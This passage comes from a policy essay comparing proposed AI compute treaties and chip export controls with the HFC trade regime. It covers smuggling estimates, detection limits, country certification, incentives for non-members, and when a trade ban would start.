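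The number of chips licensed for export can differ greatly from the number delivered. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the bureau approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, but that the records list them as "Approved, not shipped". A treaty that counted licences would overstate China's imports by the number of chips that never arrived. The HFC system avoids this problem by counting what customs officers record.

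The United States also looks at who owns the buyer. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) clarified in May that a company with a Chinese parent needs a licence even if it is in another country. The November rule on remote access takes the same approach to a data centre's customers. Checking ownership is unnecessary for HFCs, because a cylinder in Malaysia can only fill machines in Malaysia, but a Chinese company can use a chip there remotely.

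The November rule applies only when a seller knows about such customers, so it depends heavily on sellers asking about them. Data centres that already serve them have 90 days to get a licence or risk losing future exports. Unlike the draft treaty, the rule relies on one government's power over its own exports, and other countries have no say in it.

### How many chips are smuggled

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that smugglers had probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. The wide range reflects how uncertain the estimate is. The research firm SemiAnalysis has since estimated that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary.

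An H100 uses 700 watts, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about 2.1 million of them. If cooling and other equipment doubled the power needed for each chip, the figure would be about 1.1 million, slightly above the top of the earlier range. Newer chips may use more power, which would lower the count. Even 100,000 chips, the lowest estimate, could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in seven hours.

Some of the trade may pass through apparently legitimate companies. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) cites reports of deals worth $12 billion between Nvidia and Megaspeed, a Chinese company, and some of the chips may have gone to China. At the 2025 price, $12 billion would buy about 384,000 H100s. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that members of Congress are examining whether American officials mishandled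 an investigation into chip diversion, and that House Democrats want records of a Singapore case involving Nvidia. These reports don't prove how many chips moved. If they are right, though, the chips left their first destination after a recorded sale, and matching export and import records can't detect that kind of diversion.

As a remedy, Scher and colleagues suggest software updates that make chips reveal their location, perhaps bundled with security fixes so that owners want to install them. They don't expect this to stop a determined government, and an owner could decline the update. Drawing on earlier research, they think stronger built-in controls would take two to five years to develop, plus another year or two to fit to chips that officials were already tracking. Location checks would therefore catch careless smugglers long before state-backed projects, if they caught those projects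 at all.

### Nothing to measure in the air

Air measurements revealed the HFC-23 that was missing from governments' reports. A training run leaves no such trace.

Satellites are the nearest substitute. A data centre with more than 10,000 H100s usually has a large building, an electrical substation and a lot of waste heat. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find sites of about that size. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be very hard to find. But a cluster of 1,000 H100s, which satellites might well miss, could break the cap within a month.

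Satellite images also can't show whether the chips in a building are answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model, so inspectors would have to go inside to find out. For secret sites, the draft relies on spies, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. These may work, but they find one site at a time and can't produce a world total that shows how much is still hidden.

### Certifying countries

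The best-known plan for trade with outsiders is in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023). The paper proposes an International AI Organization that would set minimum safety standards and certify countries rather than companies. A country would get a certificate if it had adopted the standards in its own law and could enforce them. For example, the country might have to license models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than 1,000 chips.

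Certified countries would then stop exporting chips and other AI inputs to uncertified countries, and stop importing goods whose supply chains used AI from those countries. GovAI's summary of the plan, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, says that countries without a certificate would be "excluded from valuable trade relationships".

Trager and colleagues took the idea from aviation, shipping and finance. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well each government oversees its airlines. The United States can ban a country's airlines from American airports if it decides that the country's government falls short of the organisation's standards. The Financial Action Task Force similarly lists countries with weak controls on money laundering. The share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in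 2022. This rise is good evidence that such pressure changes laws, but weaker evidence that it reduces money laundering, which is hard to measure.

In a stronger version of the plan, a country could keep its certificate only if its own law contained the trade bans. Governments often avoid punishing each other because each hopes another will bear the cost. Under this version, they could avoid punishing an outsider only by agreeing to change the rules. The Montreal Protocol's exception for non-parties that comply has a similar condition, since they too must ban trade with other outsiders. Trager and colleagues acknowledge the drawback that if one of a few key markets left, others might follow until little of the agreement remained.

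The export ban is much more practical than the import ban. A customs officer can't tell whether an engineer used a foreign AI model to design a pump, just as one couldn't tell whether a circuit board had been cleaned with CFCs, and the ban on those boards was abandoned. Companies could record which AI models they used, but a company that wanted to cheat could leave some out.

This weakness might also matter in a trade dispute. Trager and colleagues expect the bans to satisfy World Trade Organization rules, which also have an exception for essential security interests. A tribunal might ask how much a ban contributed to safety and whether a milder measure would be enough. A government could answer those questions fairly easily for chips, but less easily for pumps.

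Scher and colleagues have since raised a more basic objection to relying on standards. They argue that nobody, including regulators and any international standards body, knows how to make very advanced AI safe. If so, a certificate would show that a country had followed the rules, but not that its AI was safe. This objection doesn't apply to the trade bans, which could enforce a compute cap just as well.

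### Outsiders in the 2025 draft treaty

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty is harsher towards countries that stay out. Members would normally refuse to sell these countries AI chips or chip-making machines, and would need permission to sell them other advanced chips, including those in smartphones. Chip sales between members would normally go ahead, but each sale of chip-making machines would at first need approval from both the United States and China. The drafters worry that a country could join, build up a chip industry and then leave.

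Countries outside the agreement could still rent chips in member countries, because inspectors would monitor how those chips were used. The drafters mention banning them from renting chips, or even from using members' AI models online, if milder measures fail.

The draft also allows members to act against an outsider that tries to build superintelligence. They would normally start with sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort they could sabotage or bomb its data centres. The Kigali Amendment only restricts trade with outsiders.

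A country could leave the treaty with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making machines first. The drafters know of no treaty that has required so much of a departing member, and a nuclear power seems unlikely to comply.

Taiwan would be hard to classify under rules on trade with non-members. It makes most of the world's AI chips, but China would be unlikely to accept it as a member state. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan isn't a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty either, but accepts international inspections under a separate arrangement with the United States. They suggest a similar arrangement for chips. An AI agreement would need this exception for Taiwan from its first day, because a strict ban on trade with non-members would cut members off from their main supplier.

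### When a ban would bring countries in

A trade ban puts most pressure on outsiders when they need the goods, when members supply nearly all of them, and when members lose little by refusing to sell. HFCs will probably meet all three conditions in 2033. AI chips clearly meet the first, since governments and companies everywhere want them.

Whether they meet the second depends on China. If the United States, China, Taiwan, the Netherlands and the makers of high-bandwidth memory all took part, a country outside the agreement would have almost nowhere to buy chips. If China stayed out and had chips to spare, it could supply every other country that stayed out.

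The third condition is the weakest. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled in the first weeks of the November rule. Some of it may return when companies get licences, and contracts can cover several years. Even so, the sum is larger than Scher's figure for the whole CFC market. Companies with that much to lose will lobby against a ban and influence some of their governments.

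### A small country that imports its chips

Suppose a small country has no chip industry, and advanced chips would be worth $200 million a year to its hospitals, banks and universities. Members of the agreement supply 95 per cent of the world's chips. If the country joins, it can buy only from members, so it gets $190 million of that value a year, and it spends $10 million a year on a register and inspections. If it stays out, it can buy only from the remaining suppliers and gets $10 million. The table also includes renting, assuming a rented chip is worth 80 per cent as much as one at home.

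| Value to the country each year | Outsiders may rent members' chips | Outsiders may not |
|---|---|---|
| If it joins | $180 million | $180 million |
| If it stays out | $162 million | $10 million |

The country gains by joining whether or not it can rent, but being able to rent shrinks the gain from $170 million to $18 million. If joining cost $30 million a year instead of $10 million, a country that could rent would do better to stay out. Members therefore have to choose between giving countries a strong incentive to join and letting people in poor or war-torn countries use AI under supervision.

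Members of an AI agreement could also lower the cost of joining. In the plan by Trager and colleagues, the international body would inspect companies for any government that asked, so a small country wouldn't need its own experts. This would partly fill the role that the Multilateral Fund has for HFCs.

Such a country is unlikely to train a dangerous model itself. Its membership would still be useful, because smugglers need countries to route chips through. The American government considers Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand risky for this reason. A member's customs service would have to report which chips arrived and which left.

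### A large country with its own chip industry

The calculation is very different for a large country that wants a million H100-equivalents a year, makes 300,000 and imports the rest. A ban would cut its supply by 70 per cent at first. If its factories increased their output by half every year, after three years they would make a million a year, although demand would probably have grown too.

The country would suffer from the ban but could still break the cap. The 300,000 chips it made in the first year could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in less than two and a half hours. A trade ban works better for HFCs, because an outsider that makes 70 per cent less gas does about 70 per cent less damage. A country with 70 per cent fewer chips might still train the model the agreement was meant to prevent.

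China is the obvious example. The threat of a ban has lost some of its force there because the United States already restricts China's chip imports. Offering access to chips might work better. As a member of the draft treaty, China could normally buy chips from other members, subject to inspection, which would be valuable to a country that now depends on American licences and smugglers. But its main reason to join would be a verified halt in the United States. Scher and colleagues therefore treat the two countries as founders and use trade mainly to get other countries to join.

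### Would a ban create new chip-makers?

A country that can't buy chips has a strong reason to make them. China is already building its own chip industry, and SemiAnalysis expects the November rule to push Chinese companies towards training models at home and running them abroad. This could leave members with less influence and less knowledge of what those companies were training.

However, advanced chips are much harder to make than refrigerants. A new producer would need EUV machines from ASML or years to develop its own. Scher and colleagues think that if the world dismantled its existing chips and factories, a country might take a decade or more to rebuild what advanced AI requires. A ban on chips alone would encourage domestic production, but banning the machines as well would slow it down. The objection is therefore weak for a small country. It is much stronger for China, which has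 a head start, and this is another reason to include China from the beginning.

### Files that need no customs officer

A thief can copy a model's weights over the internet without removing the original, and nobody can recall weights once a developer has published them. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and had released many of them openly. The draft treaty doesn't restrict their use, but it limits further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP, because training requires chips that inspectors can look for.

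The usual reply to the objection, that a file is useless without chips to run it, is true but only partly reassuring, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Data centres could also protect their files better, and Trager and colleagues would make strong security a condition of a data centre's licence. But security won't help if a model's owner chooses to publish it. Border controls can slow the training of dangerous models but are close to useless once somebody has released one.

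### The cost of a delayed start

The long wait before the HFC trade ban does limited harm, partly because traders who stockpile gas in the meantime will eventually use it up.

Chips last longer, so if the large country in the example could keep importing 700,000 a year for four years before a ban began, it would have another 2.8 million, many still working. Better algorithms would also make each chip more useful every year. The countries closest to the AI frontier would gain most from the delay.

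A ban that began at once, before the main suppliers had joined, would cut early members off from the chips they needed, as an HFC ban would have done in 2019. Negotiators could avoid this by starting the ban when particular suppliers had joined, instead of on a set date or after 70 ratifications. The condition would cover the United States, China, the Netherlands and the countries that make high-bandwidth memory, together with a separate arrangement for Taiwan.

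The parts of the ban can start at different times. The ban on chip-making machines should come first, because each machine adds to an outsider's chip supply for years, and the ban on chips should follow within months. The November rule gave shipments already on their way about a month to arrive and existing cloud services 90 days to get a licence, so short deadlines are at least possible. A ban on products made with outsiders' AI could wait until somebody works out how to enforce it.
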